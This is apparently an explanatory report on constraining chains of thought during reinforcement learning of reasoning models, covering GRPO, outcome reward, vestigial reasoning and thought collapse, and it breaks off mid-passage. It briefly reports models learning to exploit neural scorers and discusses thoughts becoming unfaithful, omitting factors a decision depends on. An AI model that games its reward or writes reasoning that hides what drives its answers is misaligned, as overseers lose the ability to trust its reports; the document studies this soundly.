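# Constraining how language models think during reinforcement learning when there is no correct reasoning to copy

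## How reinforcement learning trains a model to think

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working before they answer. Developers train them mostly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training methods, names OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 as the first models to use this training successfully, in late 2024 and early 2025. The rest of the industry soon followed. In the standard method, the score depends only on the final answer. There is no correct version of the working to score against, so developers who care what it looks like have to constrain it in some other way.

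### Tokens, thoughts and answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In reinforcement learning a rule for choosing actions is called a policy. Here the model is the policy and each token is an action. Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that training adjusts), $q$ for the prompt and $o$ for the whole response. The probability of the response is then a product over its tokens:

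$$\pi_\theta(o \mid q)=\prod_{t=1}^{|o|}\pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$$

The term $o_{<t}$ stands for everything the model has written before token $t$. Writing things down helps because, once the model has written "17 × 20 = 340", that result is part of the input to every later step. Extra text also gives the model more computation before it answers. *Thinking LLMs* (2024), a paper from Meta, points out that each token receives the same amount of computation. A model that must start its answer at once therefore has a fixed amount, however hard the question is.

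A reasoning model's response therefore consists of thoughts, also known as the chain of thought, followed by an answer. Tags usually mark the boundary. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose prompt asked for a reasoning process inside one pair of tags and an answer inside another, and set no other rules for the reasoning. The same network generates both parts in one continuous stream. The software around the model can use the split to hide the thoughts from the user or ignore them when it scores the response.

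With $z$ for the thoughts and $a$ for the answer, training tries to maximise the average reward $R$:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q,z)}\big[R(a)\big]$$

This is close to the set-up that *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) gives for the field in general. In that paper's formula, the model samples thoughts and then an answer, and the thoughts affect the reward only through the answer.

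### Outcome reward

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer or action. For arithmetic, it takes a few lines of code to implement. The prompt includes an instruction to put the final answer in a box, a pattern-matching rule extracts the number, and the checker returns 1 if it matches the stored answer and 0 otherwise. Lambert notes that the extraction works regardless of how the model arrived at the number. For programming tasks, the checker runs the model's code against a set of tests.

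*Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of AI agents, lists low cost and high reliability as the main advantages of outcome reward. The drawback is that the reward is sparse, since the model gets one number for a response that may run to thousands of tokens. Guo and colleagues deliberately accepted this drawback and avoided using neural networks to score reasoning tasks, because they had seen models learn to exploit such scorers during long training runs.

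Outcome reward can also work where no exact check exists. *Thinking LLMs* used a judge model (a language model that grades another model's output) to score responses to everyday instructions, with the thoughts removed. It then trained the model that wrote the responses to prefer the full output containing the best response, thoughts included, over the full output containing the worst.

### One step of GRPO

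Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the algorithm used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Newer methods still build on it. For example, *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization* (2026) adjusts GRPO's scores. Each training step begins with the current model writing a group of responses to one prompt, such as four responses to "What is 17 × 24?"

| Response | Thoughts | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
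|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 × 20 = 340; 17 × 4 = 68; 340 + 68 = 408 | 408 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | 24 × 10 = 240; 24 × 7 = 168; 240 + 168 = 408 | 408 | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | 17 × 20 = 340; 17 × 4 = 68; 340 + 68 = 398 | 398 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 17 × 25 = 425; 425 − 25 = 400 | 400 | 0 | −1 |

The last column holds the advantage, which measures how much better a response scored than expected. GRPO takes the group's own average as the expectation and divides by the group's standard deviation:

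$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The mean of 1, 1, 0, 0 is 0.5. Each reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages come out at +1, +1, −1 and −1. (Some code uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$. Yamani, in *Advanced Understanding of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in DeepSeekMath*, works a group of four that way and gets ±0.87. The signs and the balance stay the same.)

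More generally, if a fraction $p$ of the group is right, each right response has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one has $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. In a group of sixteen with one success, the success has an advantage of about +3.87 and each failure about −0.26. If all the responses are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all the responses are right or nearly all are wrong, as Lambert discusses. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division. The advantages in the earlier example would be ±0.5, and rare successes on hard problems would count for less.

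Next comes the update. Leaving out some normalisation, the parameters move by

$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;\sum_{i}A_i\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is the direction in parameter space that makes a given token more probable. The update moves the parameters in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. Every token in a response has the same advantage, whether it is part of the thoughts or the answer, so the advantage has the index $i$ but not $t$.

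The example shows both how crude this method is and why it works. Responses 1 and 3 are identical up to the last sum, so the pushes of +1 and −1 cancel over the text they share. This leaves a push towards "408" and away from "398", where response 3 went wrong. No correct response begins the same way as response 4, so the update suppresses its opening line, 17 × 25 = 425, along with the slip that followed, even though that line is correct and a sensible way to start. Such accidents tend to average out over many groups and prompts, but nothing in a single step guarantees it.

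GRPO also limits how far one batch can move the model. It stops pushing a token's probability once the ratio of the new probability to the old one has passed a set bound in the desired direction. With a bound of 20%, a token in a correct response whose probability has already risen from 0.5 to 0.7 gets no further push from that batch. Many versions also subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities drift from those of a fixed earlier model.

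An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gives each token its own advantage. To do this, it trains a second network, usually about as large as the language model, to predict the final reward from a partial response. Guo and colleagues explain in their supplement that they left out this network because it takes extra memory and because the reward is hard to predict for long thoughts, where the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote early on.

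DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, generating 16 responses to each of 32 questions at every step. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its thoughts also grew much longer, and it began to check its own work and try alternatives, although the reward contained no term for length or for either behavior.

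Reinforcement learning can favour thoughts even though they earn no reward themselves. Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, treat thoughts as actions that leave the outside world unchanged but alter what the policy does next. They prove, for a simplified setting, that an improvement step will replace acting with thinking only where the existing policy already does better after the thought than without it. Whether training favours thinking therefore depends on the starting model. DeepSeek's base model was trained on a lot of mathematics and code, and Guo and colleagues credit this for its ability to produce plausible solutions that reinforcement learning could then select.

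Writing out thoughts can make a model perform worse at first. In *Thinking LLMs*, asking an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write thoughts before answering cut its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, from 24.9% to 17.3%. After one round of training, it still trailed a model that had the same training but answered directly, by 31.0% to 37.6%. When each model was taken at its best round, the thinking model led by 52.5% to 48.4%, a modest lead achieved without grading the thoughts themselves.

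### Why there is rarely a reference thought

The answer key for 17 × 24 contains the correct answer, 408. A reference thought would be a piece of reasoning that trainers treat as correct in the same way. They could compare the model's thoughts with it or train the model to copy it, but they seldom have one.

A problem with one answer can usually be solved in many ways. Responses 1 and 2 split the multiplication differently, and both are sound. If response 1 were the reference, a comparison would mark response 2 down even though its reasoning is sound. Trainers also can't simply reward every chain of thought that led to a right answer. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025), a theoretical study, points out that a check on the final output alone accepts many spurious chains of thought for the same input.

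Existing text does not supply enough reasoning to copy, because people leave most of their reasoning out of what they write. A published proof omits the failed attempts, and a marketing email omits nearly all the thinking behind it. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) describes human writing on the web as a compressed form of the thinking behind it, and trains models to reconstruct the missing part, though the reconstructions are a model's guesses. Kwiatkowski and colleagues say reinforcement learning became the main approach because written-out reasoning is scarce in raw data.

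Developers could pay people to write or grade reasoning, but this is expensive. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had human labellers mark each step of a model's mathematics solutions as positive, negative or neutral, to train a reward model that scores individual steps. Their training set holds 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or about eleven labels per solution. A program could check the final answers to the same problems for almost nothing. The labellers only graded steps that a model had already written, and writing full reasoning from scratch would presumably take longer.

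Even a large collection of human reasoning might be the wrong thing to copy. *Thinking LLMs* expresses doubt that human-written thoughts would be equally useful to a language model, which has different strengths and makes different mistakes. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek skipped imitation altogether for R1-Zero because they hypothesized that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover. They add that human-written solutions often leave out the steps in which the writer reflects on and verifies the work.

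### Imitation and online reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning, the usual form of imitation, needs a complete target text $o^*$ for each prompt, and it maximises

$$\sum_t \log\pi_\theta(o^*_t\mid q,o^*_{<t})$$

Imitation raises the probability of each token in the target. The calculation is nearly the same as GRPO's with the advantage fixed at +1. But in imitation somebody else wrote the text, including the thoughts, so training can't begin without reference thoughts. In online reinforcement learning the current model writes the text itself, and the trainers need only a way to score the answer. Wrong responses are also useful, because the update lowers the probability of their tokens, and they are mistakes the model currently makes. Lambert observes that imitation usually goes through its data once or twice, whereas reinforcement learning can return to the same questions hundreds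 or thousands of times.

DeepSeek's results allow a rough comparison between imitation and reinforcement learning. The team fine-tuned an intermediate version of R1 on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human-like style. That version scored 59.0% on the AIME problems, while R1-Zero, which had no examples to imitate, scored 77.9%. The gap is consistent with the hypothesis about human reasoning patterns, though Guo and colleagues attribute it to the small number of examples. The fine-tuned version was far better at following instructions, scoring 71.7% to R1-Zero's 46.6% on a standard test, and its thoughts were meant to be easier to read. Reinforcement learning after the fine-tuning then raised the AIME score to 74.0%. Most developers now combine imitation and reinforcement learning in some order.

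### What counts as a regulariser

In statistics, a regulariser is an extra term that steers a fit towards one solution, typically a simpler one, when the data allow several. In this report, the word more broadly means any term, rule or data choice added to training that favours some thoughts over others with the same outcome reward.

Responses 1 and 2 both earn a reward of 1, so outcome reward does not favour either. A small penalty per token would favour the shorter one, and a judge model that gives higher scores to reasoning with round numbers might favour response 1. Fine-tuning on worked examples also influences the reasoning before any reward is given, because it makes some routes to 408 more probable than others from the first sample onwards. The KL penalty has a similar effect throughout training, since it penalises thoughts that were improbable under the earlier model.

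## Why rewarding only the answer leaves the thoughts open

An answer checker gives 408 the same score however the model arrived at it. Training cannot rank the thoughts that lead to the same answer if three conditions hold: the reward depends only on the answer, every token in a response gets the same advantage, and different thoughts can lead to the same answer.

Regrouping the training objective by thoughts makes the first premise precise:

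$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\sum_{z}\pi_\theta(z\mid q)\,V_\theta(z),\qquad V_\theta(z)=\sum_{a}\pi_\theta(a\mid q,z)\,R(a)$$

With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $V_\theta(z)$ is the probability that the model answers correctly after writing the thoughts $z$. Nothing else about $z$ affects the objective $J$, so moving probability from one chain of thought to another with the same $V_\theta$ leaves $J$ unchanged, even if one is a proof and the other is nonsense. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was also rewarded for the format of its output, as Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, but not for the content of its thoughts.

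### Two ways to reach 408

Take a model that always splits 17 × 24 into 17 × 20 and 17 × 4. Suppose it gets each product right nine times in ten, independently, and always adds correctly. When it slips, it writes 350 for the first product or 58 for the second. In a large group of responses, GRPO then gives these advantages:

| Thoughts | Answer | Probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 + 68 | 408 | 0.81 | +0.47 |
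| 350 + 58 | 408 | 0.01 | +0.47 |
| 340 + 58 | 398 | 0.09 | −2.13 |
| 350 + 68 | 418 | 0.09 | −2.13 |

In the second row, the first product is ten too high and the second is ten too low, so the errors cancel. That response earns the same reward as the one with correct arithmetic, so the update raises the probability of "17 × 20 = 350" as strongly per response as it raises that of "17 × 20 = 340".

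The algorithm's designers chose to spread credit evenly over tokens. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that this turns the whole response into a single choice with a single score. GRPO then comes close to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own outputs, with right responses made more likely and wrong ones less likely. In their experiments on grade-school mathematics and a number puzzle, such fine-tuning performed about as well as GRPO.

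Other algorithms, including PPO and many newer methods, give different amounts of credit to individual tokens or steps. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) surveys the newer methods. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026), for example, uses the model's attention patterns to identify the tokens that contribute most to the answer, then enlarges GRPO's update on those tokens.

Crediting each token with the exact change it makes to the probability of a right answer would only partly help in the example. That probability starts at 0.82. Writing 350 cuts it to 0.10, for a credit of −0.72, and writing 58 then raises it to 1, for a credit of +0.90. In the sound response, 340 gets +0.08 and 68 gets +0.10. The first error now counts against the model, but the second gets nine times as much credit as the correct product because it offsets the first. Credit computed from outcomes measures how much a token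 helps to reach the right answer, so it can reward a false statement.

### When sound thoughts succeed more often

Responses that reach 408 by either route earn the same reward, but a response that opens with 340 reaches 408 nine times in ten, and one that opens with 350 only one time in ten. The token 340 therefore has an average advantage of +0.21, and 350 has −1.87. Outcome reward thus favours the correct product, 340, even though no one has checked it.

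Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn this observation into a theorem about GRPO. ("Verifiable rewards" are outcome rewards that a program can check.) They call a chain of thought correct if it is logically accurate and complete. Let $c$ be the share of responses with correct thoughts, $\alpha$ the probability of a right answer after correct thoughts, and $\beta$ the probability after incorrect ones. The theorem has two assumptions:

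- Correct thoughts succeed more often, so $\alpha>\beta$.
- The group is large enough for its mean and standard deviation to be stable, and it contains both right and wrong answers.

The proof is short. The average reward is $\mu=c\alpha+(1-c)\beta$. Subtracting it from $\alpha$ and from $\beta$, and dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$, gives the expected advantages:

$$\mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{correct}]=\frac{(1-c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{incorrect}]=\frac{-c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}<0$$

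Wen and colleagues conclude that GRPO makes correct thoughts steadily more likely. In the example, $c$ is 0.81, $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is about 0.05, so correct thoughts average +0.47 and incorrect ones −2.00. The −2.00 is an average over three rows of the table, one of which, 350 + 58, still has +0.47.

Even when both inequalities hold, the proof also assumes that training can raise or lower the probability of each chain of thought by itself. Real updates act on tokens that sound and unsound thoughts share, so the conclusion can fail. Suppose the model gets each product right only four times in ten, again independently. Sound responses make up 16% of the total and always succeed, while the rest succeed 43% of the time, so $\alpha>\beta$ still holds. But a response that opens with 340 now reaches 408 only 40% of the time, because 58 usually follows, while one that opens with 350 gets there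 60% of the time. Training on this problem therefore favours 350, and by the same reasoning 58, until the model always writes 350 + 58 and gets full reward.

Other problems would normally stop this. A model that writes 17 × 4 = 58 will also get 17 × 14 wrong, because there no second error cancels the first. Much of the implicit incentive towards sound reasoning probably comes from this variety, because a flaw that is harmless or even useful on one problem rarely helps across hundreds. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption can fail when training reinforces a bias left over from pre-training because it happens to produce the right answers.

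### The evidence for an implicit incentive

Yue and colleagues measured Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K attempts at a problem is right. They found that reinforcement learning improves the score for a single attempt, but that with enough attempts the base model overtakes the trained one. They took this to mean that training only makes the model quicker to find reasoning it already had. Wen and colleagues suspected that the base model was catching up through lucky guesses. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model given a thousand attempts could easily guess the right one.

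Their alternative measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the thoughts are correct. If $D$ of $G$ sampled responses meet that standard, the estimate for one problem is

$$1-\binom{G-D}{K}\Big/\binom{G}{K}$$

An 8-billion-parameter judge model checked each chain of thought several times. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, the trained version of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed ahead of its base model at every K up to 1,024, even when a chain counted as correct only if it passed every check. The gain was less apparent on two easier problem sets and absent on Minerva, which includes many physics questions. Nearly all of this evidence depends on the judge, though the team checked some of the hardest cases by hand.

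They also reran the training and tracked the share of right answers that had correct reasoning. The average share rose slowly from the first steps onwards. By step 180 the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of those right answers still contained flawed reasoning.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, found less change. Using a larger model as a judge, they found flawed reasoning behind 20–40% of the right answers from three language models. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy climbed, but the flawed share of right answers stayed at about 30%. This is compatible with the theorem, which concerns the share of all responses. If accuracy rises from 40% to 70% and 30% of right answers remain flawed, right answers with sound reasoning grow from 28% to 49% of all responses, and those with flawed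 reasoning grow from 12% to 21%. Training can thus produce more sound reasoning without making a right answer stronger evidence of it.

The average may hide problems on which the reasoning never improves. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) identifies training examples on which the reasoning behind right answers stays poor throughout training. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes such accidental successes as a source of bias in the gradient.

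All these figures are uncertain because they rely on judge models. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, trained a small Qwen model on grade-school problems and found fewer errors in its individual steps afterwards. They distinguish this from the whole solution being valid. But the judge that tagged the errors agreed with human labels only 57.8% of the time. Ding and colleagues found that several judges were too strict, treating details such as an unsimplified fraction as flaws.

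The theorem's assumption of a large group also matters. If a model finds the right approach to a hard problem once in a hundred attempts, a group of sixteen will miss it 85% of the time. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) models how training can then settle on a wrong approach before sampling the rare right one. The paper still finds that trained models solve fewer distinct problems than their base models over many attempts, and it predicts that the losses will be mainly on problems the base model could barely solve. Because it scores final answers, it does not help settle the dispute about sound reasoning.

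### Right answers after meaningless thoughts

Formal puzzles need no judge, because a program can check every step. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The models learned to write thoughts by copying records of A*, a standard search algorithm, which listed each cell as the algorithm considered it. A second set of models learned from the same mazes and correct paths, but with each record swapped for one from an unrelated maze.

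Training on swapped records did not hurt performance. On mazes without loops, a model trained only on the paths solved 10.0%, while one trained with matching records solved 79.9%. A model trained with swapped records solved 83.3%, even though none of the thoughts it wrote were valid for the maze it was given. The team suggests that consistency matters more than meaning, since a mixture of matching and swapped records did worse than either alone.

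They then applied GRPO, which directly tested the implicit incentive. For a model trained on matching records of mazes with randomly placed walls, accuracy on new mazes of the same kind rose from 56.2% to 89.1%. Among its right answers, the share with valid thoughts fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The share of all responses with both a right answer and valid thoughts, which is the product of these two figures, fell from about 46% to 39%. It also fell on the four other kinds of maze tested. The standard for validity is strict, since one illegal step invalidates a record of thousands of tokens. In a parallel run on loop-free mazes, validity stayed at about 98%. Reinforcement learning can evidently improve accuracy while making valid thoughts less common, but it does not always do so.

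Puduppully and colleagues found that the meaning of the thoughts can matter. They used synthetic word problems for which a program can identify the quantities each step should use. Within the range of difficulty seen in training, a model trained on swapped thoughts answered 82% of problems correctly, compared with 88% for a model trained without thoughts. On harder problems with 20 operations, the model trained on swapped thoughts scored 16.5%, about what a program would get by always answering zero, while the model trained on valid thoughts scored 83.3%.

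However, valid training did not guarantee valid thoughts. On the hardest problems, with 23 operations, 31.6% of that model's right answers came with invalid thoughts. More than half of those thoughts passed every grammar and arithmetic check and failed only because a step used the wrong quantity. Such a step doesn't change the answer if the wrong quantity happens to equal the right one. Scrambling the words in the first tenth of the sentences also did not reduce accuracy, although it made the result unreadable.

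Results for question answering resemble those for mazes. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) reports that pretrained models fine-tuned on right answers did better when the accompanying thoughts were incorrect than when they were correct. Together, the experiments support the third premise in a strong form, since very different thoughts can lead to the same answers. They also suggest that the thoughts can vary less as problems get harder and the model comes to depend on the intermediate results.

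### Thoughts as actions

Thoughts need not be valid, but training teaches a model to think only where thinking already raises the expected reward. Hanna and Corrado derived that result from a "thought MDP". A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A thought MDP adds thought actions, which bring no reward and leave the world's state $s$ unchanged, but change a thought state from $\tau$ to $\tau'$. The agent's policy depends on both states.

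An optimal agent in this model never thinks. Rewards lose value with delay, by a factor $\gamma<1$ per step, so an agent that would choose the right action after thinking does better to choose it at once. Thinking pays only while the policy is imperfect. Hanna and Corrado show that an improvement step selects a thought when

$$\gamma\,v_\pi(s,\tau')>q_\pi(s,\tau,a)\quad\text{for every action }a$$

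The left side is the discounted reward that the current policy would go on to collect after the thought, and the right side is what it would collect by taking action $a$ now. (The optimality result assumes that the agent can store the best action for every state. A language model, with its fixed computation per token, may have no way to skip the intermediate steps on a long problem.)

As with $V_\theta(z)$, the condition concerns only what the policy does after the thought. In a small experiment that illustrates this, Hanna and Corrado trained an agent by imitation to walk to one corner of a grid after the letter A and to the opposite corner after B. They then rewarded it for visiting both corners in order. The agent learned to output A, walk to the first corner, output B and walk to the second. The letters had no effect on the grid. They worked because the earlier training had linked each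 one to walking to a particular corner, and any other pair of symbols would have worked as well.

To test whether language models meet the condition, the researchers gave eleven of them 1,000 addition problems with four-digit numbers, with and without the partial sums already written in the prompt. Every model was more accurate with the partial sums. One 14-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 0.9% to 95.2%, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 went from 0% to 48.8%, and the lowest accuracy with partial sums was 28.5%. The test shows that correct working helps these models when it is supplied, but it doesn't measure how often they would write it themselves, which reinforcement learning depends on.

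### Vestigial reasoning

Thoughts can also persist after they stop being useful. Suppose a model has to approve or deny loan applications, and the reward follows a hidden rule: approve Canadians and deny Americans. Early in training, the model approves some Canadians by chance after thinking about their income or credit history. Those responses score well, so the update reinforces the thoughts along with the decisions. Meanwhile, the network learns to go straight from nationality to decision. By the end, the thoughts about income contribute little, but they accompany rewarded decisions and carry no penalty, so nothing in training pushes the model to drop them. Such leftover thoughts are called vestigial reasoning, by analogy with organs that have lost their function. When experimenters trained a model on a task of this kind and then made it decide without any thoughts, it made mostly the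 same decisions, with slightly lower accuracy.

The rule can also remove useful content from the thoughts. If the reward favours applicants with negative income, thoughts that discuss income sensibly will tend to lead to decisions that earn less reward. Training then favours thoughts that leave income out, even though the decision depends on it. This is one way that thoughts become unfaithful.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how common idle thoughts are. They cut a chain of thought of $T$ tokens off after each token $k$ and recorded $p_k$, the probability that the model then gave to its eventual answer. Causal importance is the average difference between $p_k$ and the probability after the full thoughts, $p_T$:

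$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}\big(\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

JS stands for Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. A score near zero means the model had in effect settled on its answer before it began to think. A second measure, sufficiency, is based on whether another model reaches the same answer from the thoughts alone as from the thoughts and the question together.

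Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 puzzle tasks with outcome reward. The causal importance of the model's thoughts fell on 19 tasks, and their sufficiency fell on 17. On a task that involved rotating and cropping grids of numbers, the model became more accurate while its thoughts shrank to a vague plan. Thought collapse is a more extreme decline, in which thoughts become repetitive and unrelated to the situation.

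On tasks where both scores ended below 0.15, a model trained to answer directly did about as well as one trained to think. On tasks where at least one score stayed high, the model trained to think did 18 percentage points better. So the idle thoughts appeared mostly where the model could manage without them. Many of the tasks were small puzzles, and the proportions may not carry over to harder tasks, where a model is more likely to need its intermediate results.

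### What fills the gap by default

Rewarding only the answer still constrains the thoughts implicitly, because thoughts that make right answers more likely gain probability whether or not anyone inspects them. For example, *JudgeRLVR* (2026) describes how models trained mainly on final answers drift towards trying out branches, revising steps and correcting themselves. The thoughts remain open wherever several kinds succeed equally often, and other features of training then determine which kind the model produces.

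The strongest of these is the starting model. In the first example, each route to 408 has an advantage of +0.47, but the model writes the sound one 81 times as often, so training reinforces it 81 times as often. Training tends to amplify whichever successful habit was already common. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, tasks whose thoughts had high causal importance before training tended to have it afterwards (a rank correlation of 0.40), and the link was stronger for sufficiency (0.62). *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) likewise concludes that reinforcement learning improved arithmetic by changing which outputs the model produces, and left its internal representations of reasoning errors largely unchanged.

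A KL penalty ties the model to its starting habits explicitly. With $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the fixed earlier model and $\lambda$ for the strength of the penalty, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta}[R(o)]-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o\mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o\mid q)}\right]$$

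For a model flexible enough to represent any distribution over responses, the best solution has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(o\mid q)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o\mid q)\,e^{R(o)/\lambda}$$

If two responses have the same reward, the exponential factor is the same for both, so they keep the ratio they had under the earlier model. For the model that gets each product right nine times in ten, the sound route stays 81 times as common as the cancelling one. For the model that gets each right four times in ten, the cancelling route stays more than twice as common as the sound one. The penalty therefore limits drift from the earlier model whether or not that model's reasoning was good. Many developers now leave it out. Samineni and colleagues cite findings that it has little effect on performance, because GRPO's limit on the size of each update already keeps the model close to its previous version.

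Entropy terms work in the other direction. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens $v$:

$$\mathcal{H}_t=-\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v\mid q,o_{<t})\log\pi_\theta(v\mid q,o_{<t})$$

Reinforcement learning tends to reduce entropy until the responses in a group are nearly identical and the model has little left to learn from. Some developers therefore add a small multiple of the average entropy to the objective. This bonus preserves all kinds of variety, including variety in reasoning. A model that alternated between 340 + 68 and 350 + 58 would always get the right answer, and would earn a larger bonus than one that always used the sound route, 340 + 68.

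If the entropy bonus is too strong, the model's thoughts become mostly meaningless. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with two bonus coefficients. A coefficient of 0.001 was safe, but at 0.005 entropy exploded by step 40. The model spread its probability almost evenly over its whole vocabulary and wrote mostly meaningless strings. This happens because the vocabulary is so large that giving each token a little probability is the easiest way to collect the bonus.

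Their remedy applies the entropy bonus only to tokens that the model considers plausible, and only at the positions where it is most uncertain. The words at these positions are often ones such as "Once" or "Then" that set the direction of the next step. The method also keeps entropy near its initial level instead of maximising it. Over five sets of mathematics problems, the average score by majority vote was 54.6%, compared with 49.2% with an ordinary entropy bonus and 48.7% with none. The method still selects tokens using the model's own probabilities, so a false product that the model finds plausible qualifies for the bonus as readily as a true one.

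## Replacing missing reference thoughts with corrected ones

A KL penalty or an entropy bonus contains no information about whether 17 × 20 is 340 or 350. Reference thoughts could provide it, but ready-made ones are scarce. One option is to create them during training, as Guided Thought Reinforcement (GTR) does. A second model corrects each thought that the model being trained writes, and the model being trained learns to imitate the correction. GTR was developed after outcome reward alone failed to teach a model a card game.

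### Thought collapse

In the 24-point game, a player combines the numbers on four cards into a formula that equals 24, using each card once. The player here was a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. At each turn it received a picture of the cards and the formula so far, wrote a thought, and chose one number or symbol to add to the formula. A correct formula earned 10 points, while a wrong formula or an illegal move lost 1 point. Games could take more than ten turns, and some hands had no solution.

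In *GTR*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model on this game with outcome reward. Its thoughts soon stopped depending on the cards. At some points in training, the model wrote "I should append '10' to the current formula" and played 10 whatever the picture showed. In one game, it began every thought by listing its four cards, and the list kept changing although the cards did not: first 10, 6, 5, 9, then 10, 5, 4, 8, then 10, 5, 7, 8. Once the formula reached "(10-", the model made seven illegal moves in a row, each with a confident explanation based on an invented hand.

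The team named this "thought collapse". The thoughts lose their variety, no longer match the situation and lead to invalid actions. A larger model, with 13 billion parameters, declined in the same way, and doubling the training from 15,000 steps to 30,000 helped neither model. Collapse rarely arose in three simpler card and number games from the same collection. In one of them, the player moves a number along a line to a target and never needs more than five moves. Wei and colleagues conclude that outcome reward is enough guidance for short games, but that unchecked thoughts accumulate errors in long ones.

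Text-only models show a similar decline. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen models on simple games and required them to write thoughts between tags, with a small penalty for leaving the tags out. The models kept the tags but wrote less and less between them. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the average thought shrank from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 training steps. In a one-turn choice between two uncertain payoffs, it shrank from 66 to 18. Some responses earned high rewards even though their thoughts described a situation that did not exist. A model required to write thoughts in a set format will therefore write something, but it may not reason.

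Short thoughts do not always hurt performance. A model trained to play Sokoban without thoughts did about as well as one trained with them (20.7% against 21.5%), so the thoughts may have faded because they weren't helping, as vestigial reasoning does. When the payoffs in the choice game contradicted what the options' names suggested, the thoughts stayed longer and the model that wrote them did better. The collapse in the 24-point game was more serious because the agent could not play without reading its cards.

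### Outcome reward for a whole turn

The method that collapsed was RL4VLM, which Zhai, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models as Decision-Making Agents via Reinforcement Learning*, had introduced the year before. It uses PPO but treats each turn, thought and action together, as a single move with one advantage $A$. With $s$ for the current state, PPO minimises

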